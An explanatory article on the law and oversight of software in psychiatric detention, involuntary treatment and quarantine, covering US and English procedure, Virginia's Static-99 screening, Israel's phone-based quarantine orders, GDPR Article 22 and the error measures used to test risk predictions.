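# Accountability and oversight of AI-directed detention and involuntary treatment in healthcare

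## How people are detained and treated without consent, and what software does in the process

Detention in healthcare means keeping a person in a hospital or other place by legal authority and without valid consent. The best-known form is psychiatric detention, which US law calls involuntary or civil commitment and people in England and Wales call "sectioning", after the numbered sections of the Mental Health Act 1983. Involuntary treatment is separate from detention and means giving a patient medication or another intervention without their consent, also under legal authority. The patient has usually committed no crime, and both powers rest largely on a forecast of what may happen if nobody intervenes.

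Software is now used in detaining and treating people without consent. Some programs scan messages for signs that the writer may attempt suicide. Some calculate a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely an event such as violence or suicide is. Others draft the clinical notes that a doctor or tribunal later reads. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It is harder to assign when part of the reasoning behind a decision comes from a product that a company built and a hospital only uses. Assigning it requires knowing who does what in the ordinary process.

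### From the first alert to release

Suppose a man with schizophrenia has stopped taking his medication, has barely eaten for a week and believes his neighbours are poisoning him. His sister calls the emergency services. Her call is the alert, but the alert could equally have come from a family doctor, a passer-by or a computer.

In a typical US state, a police officer or clinician can begin an emergency hold, a short detention for examination, without first getting a judge's approval. The hold often lasts up to 72 hours. State laws differ on quite basic points. In *Involuntary Civil Commitment*, a legal report for the US Congress, Rogers (2023) contrasts Arizona, where "any responsible individual" may apply for a court-ordered evaluation, with Connecticut, where the statute does not specify who may file for commitment. In England and Wales, a police officer who finds the man in the street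 can take him to a "place of safety", normally a hospital, under section 136 of the 1983 Act. The hold lasts up to 24 hours, and a doctor can extend it by 12. Police would generally need a magistrate's warrant to remove him from his own home. If he were already on a ward as a voluntary patient, a nurse could stop him from leaving for up to six hours.

The next step is an examination. In the US, a psychiatrist or another physician usually examines the patient and either releases them or seeks a longer commitment. In England and Wales, two doctors examine the patient in person, and an approved mental health professional (AMHP), most often a specially trained social worker, interviews them. *Mental health crisis care* (2026), a report by England's patient safety investigator, HSSIB, links prolonged stays in emergency departments to late assessments and to a shortage of beds for patients recommended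 for admission.

The two systems differ at the next stage. In the US, the hospital (or in some states a relative or a public attorney) petitions a court. A judge, or sometimes a jury, decides after notice and a hearing, at which the state must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. In England and Wales, no judge takes part in the admission. The AMHP, or in rare cases the nearest relative, applies to the hospital's managers and attaches the two medical recommendations. Once the hospital admits the man on those papers, it can hold him for up to 28 days under section 2, for assessment, or up to six months under section 3, for treatment.

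His hearing comes afterwards, if he applies to a tribunal or the managers refer his case. England uses the First-tier Tribunal, while Wales has its own Mental Health Review Tribunal. The Welsh parliament changed the criterion for the Welsh tribunal's medical members in the Mental Health Review Tribunal for Wales (Membership) Act 2026. The timing of the hearing affects oversight of software, because a lawyer in a US court can challenge a doubtful risk score before the long commitment begins, whereas in England the man may have spent weeks in hospital before a tribunal sees the same score.

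To detain a patient beyond the authorised period, a US hospital has to go back to court before the period ends. In England and Wales, the responsible clinician, who has overall charge of the case, can renew the detention without a judge by examining the patient and sending a report to the hospital managers. The clinician can also release the patient at any time, as can the tribunal, the managers and (unless the clinician blocks it) the nearest relative. In US states, the hospital or the court usually decides on release.

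### The grounds for detention

Most detention laws require a mental disorder, a danger or risk of serious harm connected with it, and the absence of a less restrictive way to deal with that danger. Rogers describes two old justifications for these grounds. Under *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), the state cares for people who cannot care for themselves. Under the police power, it protects public safety. US states relied mainly on *parens patriae* until the mid-1970s and have relied more on the police power since. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court barred states from simply confining a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom.

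*The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), a review in a forensic psychiatry journal, describes how several US states are again widening the grounds for commitment. New York amended its law in 2025 so that a "substantial risk of harm" may include being unable to meet one's basic needs for food, shelter or medical care. In 2023, California added severe substance use disorder and extended "gravely disabled" to people who cannot secure their own safety or necessary medical care, although the state auditor had found in 2020 that the problem was too little capacity and had seen no evidence for wider criteria. Patients committed under the state's law waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed.

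The same review cites Lee and Cohen's figures from 25 states for 2011 to 2018, in which emergency detentions ranged from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. Serious mental illness surely does not vary 33-fold between states, so law, local habit and record-keeping must explain much of the gap. A model trained on past detentions in Florida will therefore partly reproduce Florida's detention practices.

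### What the Mental Health Act 2025 changes

The law in England and Wales is moving in the other direction. The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, amends the 1983 Act, which remains the source of the powers to detain and treat. None of the changes in this table is in force yet.

| Matter | Law now in force | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2 (assessment) | Disorder that warrants detention in hospital, in the interests of the patient's health or safety or to protect others | Disorder as before, plus possible serious harm whose nature, degree and likelihood justify detention |
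| Section 3 (treatment) | Treatment necessary for health, safety or the protection of others, and not possible without detention | Possible serious harm without treatment, and no way to provide the treatment without detention |
| Autism or learning disability | Can support detention under section 3, with extra conditions for learning disability | No section 3 detention without a co-occurring psychiatric disorder |
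| Length of section 3 detention | Six months, a further six, then a year at a time | Three months, a further three, then six, then a year at a time |
| Patient's time to apply to the tribunal | 14 days (section 2); first six months (section 3) | 21 days; first three months |
| Automatic referral of section 3 patients | At six months, then every three years for adults | At three months, by twelve months, then yearly |
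| Patient's representative | Nearest relative, whom the statute picks | Nominated person, whom the patient can choose |
| Police stations as places of safety | Possible for adults in limited circumstances | No longer possible |

The word "likelihood" in the new grounds will probably interest companies that sell risk scores. But the clinician must also consider the nature and degree of the harm and whether detention is needed to prevent it. A score for the probability of violence covers only one part of that test, so a doctor who relies on the score alone has not applied the statute.

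Section 4 of the 2025 Act deals with prediction more directly. Integrated care boards, which commission local health services in England, will have to keep registers of people with autism or a learning disability who have "specified risk factors for detention". Regulations will list these factors, which the Secretary of State must consider to increase the probability of detention. A person must consent to being included or, if they lack the capacity to decide, the board must consider inclusion to be in their best interests. The registers are meant to keep people out of hospital. Boards must take them into account when commissioning services and must seek to meet people's needs without detaining them. Using a register to calculate a score that supports detention would contradict the register's purpose.

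A few technical sections of the Mental Health Act 2025 took effect immediately, and another group followed on 18 February 2026, according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* (Mental Health Law Online, 2025). The second group mostly concerns transfers from prison and other custody, and patients under special restrictions who are released into the community with conditions. The Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026 brought two more sections into force on 6 April, one of which extends the Human Rights Act 1998 to certain private care providers. *Mental Health Act resources*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reported no time-frame for the rest.

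Implementation depends first on a new Code of Practice, the statutory guidance for staff. The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in April 2026 that a formal consultation would come in early 2027 (*Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists warns that full implementation may take ten years (*Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). A hospital that buys software now therefore needs it to fit both the old wording and the new, which may quite possibly take effect before the contract ends. *MH Bill updated Keeling Schedule* (2026), by the barrister Alex Ruck Keene, is an unofficial text of the 1983 Act with the amendments written in, which makes the two wordings easier to compare.

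### Authority to detain and authority to medicate

Authority to detain a patient does not always include authority to medicate them. Under US law, commitment does not by itself settle whether a patient may refuse treatment, and many states require a further court order or an administrative review before staff may medicate an objecting patient outside an emergency.

In England and Wales, whether staff can treat a detained patient for mental disorder without consent depends on the type of detention. The Mental Health Act gives them no power to do so during a police hold under section 136 or a nurse's six-hour hold. Under sections 2 and 3, they can give medication for mental disorder without the patient's consent for the first three months. After that, they need either the patient's consent, certified by a clinician, or a certificate from an independent second-opinion doctor.

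The 2025 Act would bring this safeguard forward for patients who have the capacity to decide and do not consent. Except in urgent cases, medication would need a "compelling reason" and a second-opinion certificate from the start. The definition is weaker than the phrase suggests, because a compelling reason exists if no appropriate alternative is available or if the patient has not consented to any of the alternatives either. If a patient refuses every drug, that refusal therefore counts as a compelling reason, and the patient's remaining protection is the second doctor's judgment that the treatment is appropriate and that the treating clinician followed the proper steps. Those steps include identifying and evaluating alternative treatments, so a clinician who simply accepted a computer's recommended dose would not have followed them. For patients who consent, or who lack capacity and have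 no conflicting advance decision or decision-maker, the three-month period would be shortened to two.

### Quarantine

Public-health law provides the other medical form of detention. Isolation separates people who have an infectious disease, and quarantine separates people who may have caught one. Both are meant to prevent the infection of others, so they can apply to people who have no mental disorder and are able to make their own decisions. In the US, state and local health officials hold most of these powers, while the federal government can act on arrivals from abroad and on spread between states. In England and Wales, a magistrate can order a person into hospital or isolation for up to 28 days at a time under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Here too, the power to detain does not include the power to treat, though the order can compel a medical examination.

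### What software does at each stage

The table shows the same man's path through the psychiatric process. The last column lists the people who hold the legal power, regardless of the software's output.

| Stage | What software can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Score posts, messages or health records for risk and notify staff or police | The officer or clinician who responds |
| Emergency hold | Filter and rank cases, so that some reach a clinician sooner than others or not at all | Police officer or clinician |
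| Examination | Transcribe the interview, draft the note, calculate a risk score | Examining doctors and, in England and Wales, the AMHP |
| Application or petition | Find available doctors, fill in and send legal forms | AMHP and hospital managers; in the US, the petitioner and then the court |
| Hearing | Summarise records for reports and evidence | Judge, jury or tribunal |
| Treatment and ward care | Watch patients through cameras or sensors; recommend or adjust a dose | Nurses and the prescribing clinician |
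| Renewal and release | Score the risk of violence or readmission; track location after discharge | Responsible clinician, court or tribunal |

These uses are at different stages of development. Automatic dosing is found mainly in devices such as insulin pumps, while in psychiatry the software usually makes a recommendation that a prescriber can reject. Several other uses are years old. *Digitising Involuntary Psychiatric Intervention and Other Coercive Measures*, a survey of practice up to about 2021, describes software at Facebook that detected users who expressed suicidal intent. The company reported in 2018 that it had sent first responders on more than 1,000 "wellness checks", but the survey found no public research on how accurate the alerts were.

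The survey also covers an online platform that helps professionals in England find doctors for Mental Health Act assessments. More than 70% of NHS trusts reportedly used it, and one trust's chief executive called it "the Uber of finding doctors". Rules on location tracking differ between jurisdictions. Two in Australia let health services impose GPS devices on forensic patients (people in psychiatric care through the criminal justice system), England and Wales require the patient's consent, and Nova Scotia forbids the practice.

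An overseer who counts only wrongful detentions would miss people who are wrongly turned away from care. Under an English scheme called Serenity Integrated Monitoring, services flagged people who often came to them in crisis, and police officers contacted those people to discourage "unnecessary" use of emergency care. One NHS doctor told journalists of having to turn away a woman because she was on the scheme, even though she had attempted suicide several times.

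No jurisdiction is known to let software order psychiatric detention by itself. The 1983 Act assigns each step to a specified person or body, and the 2025 Act leaves this unchanged. In US states, a judge or jury orders commitment. But software can shape a case well before any of these people see it. If a filter ranks the sister's call as routine, perhaps nobody will examine her brother that day. If a drafting tool inserts a threat he never made, both doctors, the AMHP and the tribunal may read it, and each may assume a colleague heard it.

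### Whether such detention can be justified at all

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the UN disability convention of 2006, rejects the assumption made so far that a state may detain people on grounds that include mental disorder. It bases its view on two articles of the convention. Article 12 gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its first general comment, of 2014, the committee took this to mean that states must replace decisions made *for* a person with support for the person's own decisions, and that forced psychiatric treatment violates the convention. Article 14 provides that "the existence of a disability shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". Under the committee's 2015 guidelines, this applies even where the law also requires danger to self or others, because the law still singles out people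 with a diagnosis, while dangerous people without one stay free until the criminal law applies.

The drafting history supports the committee's position. During the negotiations, some states wanted the article to forbid detention based "solely" on disability, but the final text omits that word.

Most governments nevertheless read the article as forbidding detention based on disability alone but allowing it when disability is combined with a serious risk. Australia and Norway formally declared that the convention allows compulsory treatment as a last resort. New Zealand, also a party, passed a new mental health law in July 2026 that keeps compulsory care. The New Zealand Government's *Biggest mental health law change in over 30 years* (2026) lists independent advocacy, more support for patients' own decisions and an end to seclusion for young people among the new safeguards. The UN is also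 divided, because its Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, accepts detention that is necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm.

The European Court of Human Rights sides with the governments. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly permits the lawful detention of "persons of unsound mind". In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the Court set three conditions: objective medical expertise must establish a true mental disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to warrant confinement, and confinement may last only as long as the disorder persists. In *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), the Court acknowledged the UN committee's guidelines but held that Article 5, as currently interpreted, does not prohibit detention on the basis of impairment.

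A practical objection to the committee's position is that some people in acute psychosis refuse all support and would end up in prison or dead without civil detention. The usual evidence is the American experience of closing psychiatric hospitals, which is weaker evidence than people often suppose. Raphael and Stoll attributed 4 to 7% of the growth in US imprisonment between 1980 and 2000 to the closures. According to the psychiatry review that cites them, this figure is conservative because it leaves out jails. The US also never built the community services that the committee's approach depends on, so the closures were hardly a fair test of it.

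For now, the governments' reading prevails in court. The committee's interpretations do not bind national courts, the US has never ratified the convention, and the UK has ratified it without making it part of domestic law. An advocate can still cite the committee. If the committee is right, a risk score that counts a psychiatric diagnosis towards detention is discriminatory, however accurate it is. Under the European Court's test, accuracy matters, but a score cannot replace the medical expert who must find a true mental disorder.

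## Deciding whether a system advises, filters or decides

Hospitals and agencies often describe their software as "decision support", which implies that a person makes the decision. The procedure around the software determines whether anyone does, and two hospitals can use the same product in very different ways. An overseer must therefore first establish what role the system plays.

For most systems, a simple test is whether the outcome would change if the output changed but the person's circumstances stayed the same. If it would, the next question is whether anyone could have prevented that outcome. That person would need the authority to reject the output, enough information to see that it might be wrong, and time to act before the outcome took effect.

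Whether a system advises or decides depends both on whether its score changes outcomes and on whether anyone could disagree with it. A score that never changes an outcome is a waste of money, and a good one will sometimes persuade a doctor to change course. A changed outcome therefore shows that the software made the decision only if nobody was in a position to disagree.

Suppose that software ranked the sister's call to the emergency services as routine and nobody visited her brother. The rank changed the outcome if a clinician would have seen him that evening had the call been ranked "urgent", with his illness, his week without food and her words all the same. If a dispatcher had listened to the call and was free to send someone anyway, the software was advising the dispatcher. If nobody looks at routine calls until the next day, it was filtering.

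| Role | What happens if only the output changes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The outcome may change, because someone takes the output into account | The person who decides, and who looks at every case |
| Filters | The person reaches a decision-maker, or fails to | Nobody, for people the filter removes; the decision-maker, for everyone else |
| Decides | The outcome changes too | Nobody beforehand; at most an appeal body afterwards |

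A system's role can change with the time of day. A consultant may weigh a violence score carefully on a weekday afternoon, while at 3 a.m. a junior nurse has instructions to act on any score at or above a set threshold.

Whether a system advises, filters or decides depends as much on staff habits as on the written procedure. An overseer can compare people who scored just below and just above a threshold. They are probably quite similar, so if their outcomes differ sharply, the threshold is likely to be the reason. Staff may rarely disagree with the software because it is right, so cases in which other evidence contradicted its output are more informative than the overall rate of disagreement. The overseer also needs records of the people the system screened out, but many organisations keep records only of those it flagged.

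### A checklist as a filter: Virginia

Virginia's experience with a filter, a ten-question checklist that involved no AI, is unusually well documented. The state can detain some people convicted of sexual offences after they finish their prison sentences. A court must first find that a mental abnormality or personality disorder makes it difficult for the person to control his predatory behaviour, and therefore makes him likely to commit sexually violent acts. He then usually stays in a secure treatment centre until a court decides he can leave.

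JLARC's *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012), an audit completed for the state legislature in 2011, describes how cases reached that court. About ten months before a prisoner's release, corrections staff scored him on the checklist. If he reached the threshold, a psychologist or psychiatrist interviewed him, a seven-member committee voted on a recommendation, and the attorney general's office decided whether to petition for commitment. If it did, a judge or jury decided the case by clear and convincing evidence. If he scored below the threshold, he was released at the end of his sentence without any of these steps.

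In 2006 the legislature wrote a checklist, the Static-99, and a threshold score into the statute. The threshold was 5, or 4 for certain offences against a child under 13. No other state had set a specific instrument and score by law.

Staff complete the Static-99 from the prisoner's file, without meeting him. Nine of the ten questions are worth one point each. He gets a point if he

- is under 25;
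- has never lived with a lover for at least two years;
- has a conviction for non-sexual violence as part of the current case;
- has an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence;
- has four or more earlier sentencing dates;
- has a conviction for a sexual offence without physical contact;
- has had a victim who was not a relative;
- has had a victim who was a stranger;
- has had a male victim.

The remaining question, on earlier sexual offences, is worth up to three points, so the maximum total is 12. Each total corresponds to the reconviction rate among past offenders with the same score.

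Suppose a 24-year-old who has never lived with a partner has one earlier conviction for a sexual offence and has now assaulted a woman he did not know. He gets one point each for his age, never having lived with a partner, the earlier conviction, the victim being unrelated to him and the victim being a stranger. That makes 5, so he goes on to a full evaluation. A 25-year-old with an otherwise identical file would score 4 and would be released from prison without one.

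The choice of checklist had a large effect. Under the previous checklist, a four-item test called the RRASOR, 5% to 7% of Virginia prisoners with a qualifying conviction met the threshold each year. After the switch, 22% to 26% did. The legislature had also lengthened the list of qualifying crimes from four to 28, but JLARC attributed most of the growth to the new checklist and its threshold.

Between July 2006 and mid-2011, staff scored 3,140 prisoners. About 76% fell below the threshold, and the state could not commit any of them. Courts found that about 40% of the others met the legal definition. A higher score made that finding somewhat more likely, but JLARC concluded that reaching the threshold was the stronger indicator. Over the same period, 333 prisoners avoided review by scoring 4, one point below the 285 who scored 5 and had to undergo it.

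The Virginia system did worst on the second part of the test, whether anyone could have stopped the outcome. One prisoner, whose victim was under 13, told a counsellor that he was still attracted to children and feared he could not control himself after release. The counsellor alerted the screening unit. But the checklist has no question about stated intentions, so the man scored 3, and the state released him without further review. Staff had the information and the time to act on it, but not the authority. One official estimated there might be three to five such prisoners a year. Staff also had to send some men for full evaluation even though they were too ill to reoffend.

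Officials' beliefs about their own powers were part of the problem. The statute allowed a similar score on "a comparable, scientifically validated instrument", which JLARC read as permission to switch instruments. But the corrections department, the behavioural health department and the attorney general's office all thought they had to keep using the original Static-99. An overseer should therefore read the rules and also ask staff what they think they are allowed to do.

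Their belief mattered once the developers of the Static-99 revised its risk estimates. A score of 5 originally corresponded to a 32% chance of reoffending within five years. The updated estimate was 17%, and on a revised checklist, the Static-99R, a score of 5 corresponded to 11% in an ordinary sample of offenders. One developer told JLARC that the original figures were "a fluke in the data".

JLARC then looked at 275 people whom the state had sent for review based on their scores on the old version after it could have adopted a newer one. It found that 224 of them would not have met a comparable threshold on the newer versions. Courts had already committed 30 of the 224, and JLARC expected them to commit about 25 more. The figure of 224 depends on treating a score of 7 on the newer versions as equivalent to a 5 on the old one. On the Static-99R's estimates for an ordinary sample, a 9 would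 be a closer match, so 224 may be too low.

With an up-to-date checklist, no court would have considered committing these 30 men, which is a good reason to re-examine their cases. The figures do not show that the commitments were wrong, since evaluators had judged that nearly half of the 224 met the legal definition and a court had to agree before committing anyone.

People made every decision after the filter, and a judge could give a man's actual behaviour more weight than a statistical prediction, according to *Determining the Likelihood of Future Offenses in SVP Hearings* (Riggs Romaine and Pinals, 2011). But among the ten busiest evaluators, the share of prisoners found to meet the definition ranged from 28% to 75%. Evaluators chose their cases by location and schedule, and JLARC found no measurable difference in the type of offender that would explain the gap. When an evaluator found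 that a prisoner met the definition, courts agreed 90% of the time.

The same test can also be applied to the evaluators. If the prisoner stays the same and only the evaluator changes, the outcome may well change. JLARC recommended more professional discretion at the screening stage, which would have helped with the man who scored 3. But its own figures suggest that discretion brings a different kind of inconsistency, so it also recommended a second evaluation where opinions conflicted and a review of evaluators with unusually high or low rates.

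### What happens in Virginia when the score is wrong

The Virginia Supreme Court had already considered whether the score was only a screening aid. Staff had given Ellis Miles a 4 on the RRASOR, the minimum at the time, but they had miscounted his convictions, and his correct score was 3. The state argued that the score was "merely a convenient, objective way" of narrowing the prison population. Justice Keenan's opinion in *Ellis Lorenzo Miles v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2006) rejected this, partly because the state had conceded that it would not have pursued Miles without the mistaken score. The court applied much the same test as the one above.

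The state obtained a rehearing in the Supreme Court of Virginia and lost again in June 2007 (*Miles v. Commonwealth (order)*, 2007). On the same day, the court decided the case of Leo Shelton, whom the corrections department had scored at 5. The state's own psychologist corrected the score first to 2 and later to 3, but a trial judge still found that Shelton met the legal definition and committed him. In *Leo M. Shelton v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2007), the court held, in an opinion by Keenan, that the state could not proceed against a man whose correct score was below the minimum, and it dismissed the petition for good. Two justices agreed with the result in both cases but not with the reasoning. They thought the rule would encourage disputes between experts over whether a score was correct.

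The rulings had little effect beyond these cases. Under a new section of the statute that took effect on 1 July 2007, the screening rules are only "procedural". Courts must presume that officials substantially complied with them unless the prisoner shows a failure caused by gross negligence or willful misconduct.

Troy Giddens had difficulty contesting his score on the Static-99. He had scored exactly 5, including a point for never having lived with a partner for two years, but he said he had done so twice. The screening unit did not reply to his letter, and the corrections department declined to act on his grievance because it considered the matter one for the court. He also wrote to the attorney general's office. A trial judge believed him and dismissed the case.

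McCullough's opinion in *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Troy Lamar Giddens, Sr* (2018) reversed that decision and declared *Shelton* "no longer good law". The records gave the department good reason to doubt Giddens. According to one, he had lived with his wife for only a year and a half, and he had scored at least 5 four times in five years. But under the 2018 decision, a wrong score does not end a case if officials took some care over it, even when the score makes the difference between release and review.

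The filter is now less rigid. The Code of Virginia's *Database of prisoners convicted of sexually violent offenses* (2015) still specified the Static-99 and the scores of 5 and 4, but it let the corrections director refer a lower-scoring prisoner because of aggravating circumstances, or exclude a prisoner too ill to be a threat. In 2018 the legislature removed the checklist and the scores. The current Code of Virginia's *Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* requires "an evidence-based assessment protocol" approved by the corrections director and the behavioural health commissioner. The commissioner must report the screening instrument, the criteria and the numbers to legislators every year.

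Smith (2025), the commissioner, describes the protocol in the latest of these reports. Staff use the Static-99R together with other factors that research has linked to reoffending. From 2020 to 2025, they referred between 7% and 11% of the prisoners they screened. By Smith's count, which is partly estimated for the last two years, courts found that 62% to 72% of those referred met the definition. Smith takes this as a sign that the new protocol identifies high-risk offenders more accurately. That may be right, but a stricter filter would also be expected to raise the rate among those referred. To distinguish between these explanations, the state would need to know how many of the people it screened out went on to commit serious offences, and the report has no figures on that.

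### Quarantine orders from phone data

In Virginia, a high score led to an interview, but in Israel in 2020, a match between two phones could lead directly to an order to stay at home. The government had told the Shin Bet, its domestic security agency, to use phone data to find people who had been near a confirmed coronavirus patient. Michigan Public (2021) reported that those people then received text messages ordering them into quarantine.

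On the working test, this system came close to deciding. A different location match would have changed a person's legal position, even if they had spent the evening in the same place. A phone's location does not show whether there was a wall between two people. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020), the government's auditor, found that the system could send many people into isolation who had not been in close contact with a patient. He recommended making the phone data part of a full investigation that included questioning the patient, so this was evidently not already standard practice.

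The available figures measure several different things:

- The Shin Bet identified 394,701 people as exposed, compared with 132,762 found by the Health Ministry's investigators, according to the comptroller's figures in Israel Hayom (2020).
- The Health Ministry accepted 62% of the appeals against quarantine orders in July and August 2020, according to the same report.
- A Health Ministry representative told a parliamentary committee that the system had wrongly sent more than 12,000 people into quarantine (*The Jerusalem Post's 12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*).
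- Nearly 50,000 people left quarantine after appealing, according to Israel National News.
- Only about 3.5% of the people identified as contacts turned out to have the virus, as the comptroller said later in Ynet News' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*.

The last figure does not mean that 96.5% of the orders were mistakes, because most people exposed to an infection do not catch it. An order was mistaken if the person had not been in close contact with a patient, whether or not they later fell ill. The 62% is closer to a measure of mistakes, but it cannot be applied to everyone who received an order, because people with a good case were presumably more likely to appeal. Others may have stayed at home for the full period without learning that the match was wrong.

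The appeals were a real safeguard, but they came late. They went to the Health Ministry, and the Shin Bet helped answer them, according to an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel. The audit also mentions random quality checks and regular reports from the agency's lawyers to the State Attorney. Recipients could hardly have discovered some errors on their own, such as when the agency had tracked the phone number used to book a coronavirus test and that number was not the patient's. Because quarantine lasted only about two weeks, a slow appeal helped very little.

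Defenders of the system argued that it saved many lives. According to the comptroller's audit, the agency's work located an estimated 40% to 60% of patients outside the families of known patients. But Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) cites an Intelligence Ministry figure that surveillance alone accounted for 7% of detected cases by December 2020. The two figures are compatible, since human investigators may have found many of the same people. The 7% figure better indicates the share of cases Israel would have missed by relying only on investigators.

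Israel's Supreme Court intervened twice. It first ruled that the government needed a specific law to keep authorising the tracking, rather than emergency regulations, according to ACRI (2021), a civil rights group that brought the challenge. In March 2021, six of seven judges ruled against unlimited authorisation under that law, as Israel's mission in Geneva explains in *The legality of using surveillance technology*. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) points out that the court did not strike the law down. However, the court required clear criteria and gave the government two weeks to limit the tracking to confirmed patients who refused to answer investigators' questions, which made a conversation with a human investigator the default.

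China's health codes operated on a far larger scale. From February 2020, phone apps gave residents a green, yellow or red code. In Hangzhou, one of the first cities to use them, a yellow code could mean seven days of isolation and a red code 14 days. Guards at stations, shops and housing compounds checked the colour but had no authority to question it. People could ask local officials to correct a code, but the authorities explained little about how the software assigned codes, and no official national error rate is known.

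Officials abused the codes in 2022, after several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When customers tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, many found that their codes had turned red. The city's Communist Party discipline body later reported that officials had improperly given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials. The depositors' health had not changed, but the change of colour alone was enough to stop people from travelling. People were involved at both ends of the system, but the guards who met the depositors could not correct the codes, and the officials who could correct them were misusing them.

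### When a score is legally a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Detention has legal effects. Refusing someone crisis care would probably count as similarly significant, since European regulators list access to health services as an example in their guidance.

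Under the regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A hospital's decision would therefore still count as "solely" automated if a doctor just signed whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, and SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only helped prepare it. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

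The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that could explain it would be exempt. The right to an explanation matters most when a patient prepares for a hearing. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it can be breached even if the person does not object.

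The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to hospitals is an inference, though a fairly strong one, since little of the reasoning depends on banking. If a hospital's doctors detain nearly everyone whose risk score is above 8 and almost nobody below it, calculating the score is probably a decision under Article 22, even though a doctor signs every form. It probably is not if the doctors examine each patient and regularly depart from the score. The Court set no percentage for how often doctors must follow the score, so many systems will fall in between. The best evidence either way is records of how often they follow it, especially when other evidence conflicts with it.

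Who calculates the score also matters. SCHUFA calculated its scores itself and sent them to banks. A developer that runs a scoring service in the same way could be making the legal decision, whatever the terms of its contract with the hospital. If the hospital runs the software on its own records and for its own purposes, the hospital will normally be responsible for both the score and the detention.

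Article 22 would not cover some systems that the working test identifies. Virginia's psychologists scored the Static-99 by reading files and adding up points, which is hardly automated processing, even though the total decided the outcome for about 2,400 prisoners who fell below the threshold. The same checklist could come under Article 22 if software extracted the answers from the files. An automated filter may remove a person without any human involvement, so Article 22 can be easier to apply to a triage tool that silently screens out a caller than to a risk score on a doctor's screen.

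Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient facing detention can hardly freely consent to an automated decision to detain them, so in practice a hospital would need a specific law. An EU country could perhaps have authorised something like Israel's text messages this way, if the law was proportionate and protected recipients. Police forces come under separate EU rules on automated decisions, which may apply when software alerts officers.

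The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. UK courts may consider *SCHUFA* but need not follow it.

For most kinds of personal data, the UK's new rules are more permissive than the EU's. An organisation may generally make significant automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK still prohibits such decisions when they are based even partly on health data, with two narrow exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the processing. The second applies if the decision is necessary for a contract,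 or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest in the processing.

A fully automated detention under the Mental Health Act 1983 would therefore almost certainly be unlawful in England and Wales, because the Act authorises detention only when particular people have carried out each step. Harder cases will involve doctors who sign after seeing little more than a score, and filters, where often no statute specifies who must look at a caller's case. The government can also make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A lawyer advising a hospital on such a system needs to check for any that apply, since they could settle the question regardless of what happens on the ward.

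## Testing a prediction before it affects anyone's liberty

Once an overseer knows how much depends on a score, they need to find out how often it is wrong, in which direction and about whom. Developers often report a single accuracy figure, but a system can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

### The main error measures

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide in the next three months, and a hospital group runs a model on all 10,000 to identify them.

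Sensitivity is the share of people the system flags among those who will have the event. If it is 60%, the system flags 30 of the 50 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of people the system leaves unflagged among those who will not have the event. If it is 93%, the false positive rate is 7%, and the system wrongly flags about 697 of the other 9,950 patients.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
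|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 697 | 727 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,253 | 9,273 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 30 out of 727, or about 4%, so there are 23 false alarms for every correct flag. The system classifies 93% of all patients correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify 99.5% correctly.

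Most flags are wrong mainly because suicide attempts are rare. The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, is about 8.6 here. A flag multiplies the odds of an attempt by this number, raising them from 50:9,950, or 1:199, to about 1:23. If 1,600 of the 10,000 patients were going to attempt suicide, the same system would find 960 of them and wrongly flag 588 others, so 62% of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags that a developer measures in a high-risk clinic can therefore be accurate there but badly mislead a general hospital that buys the model.

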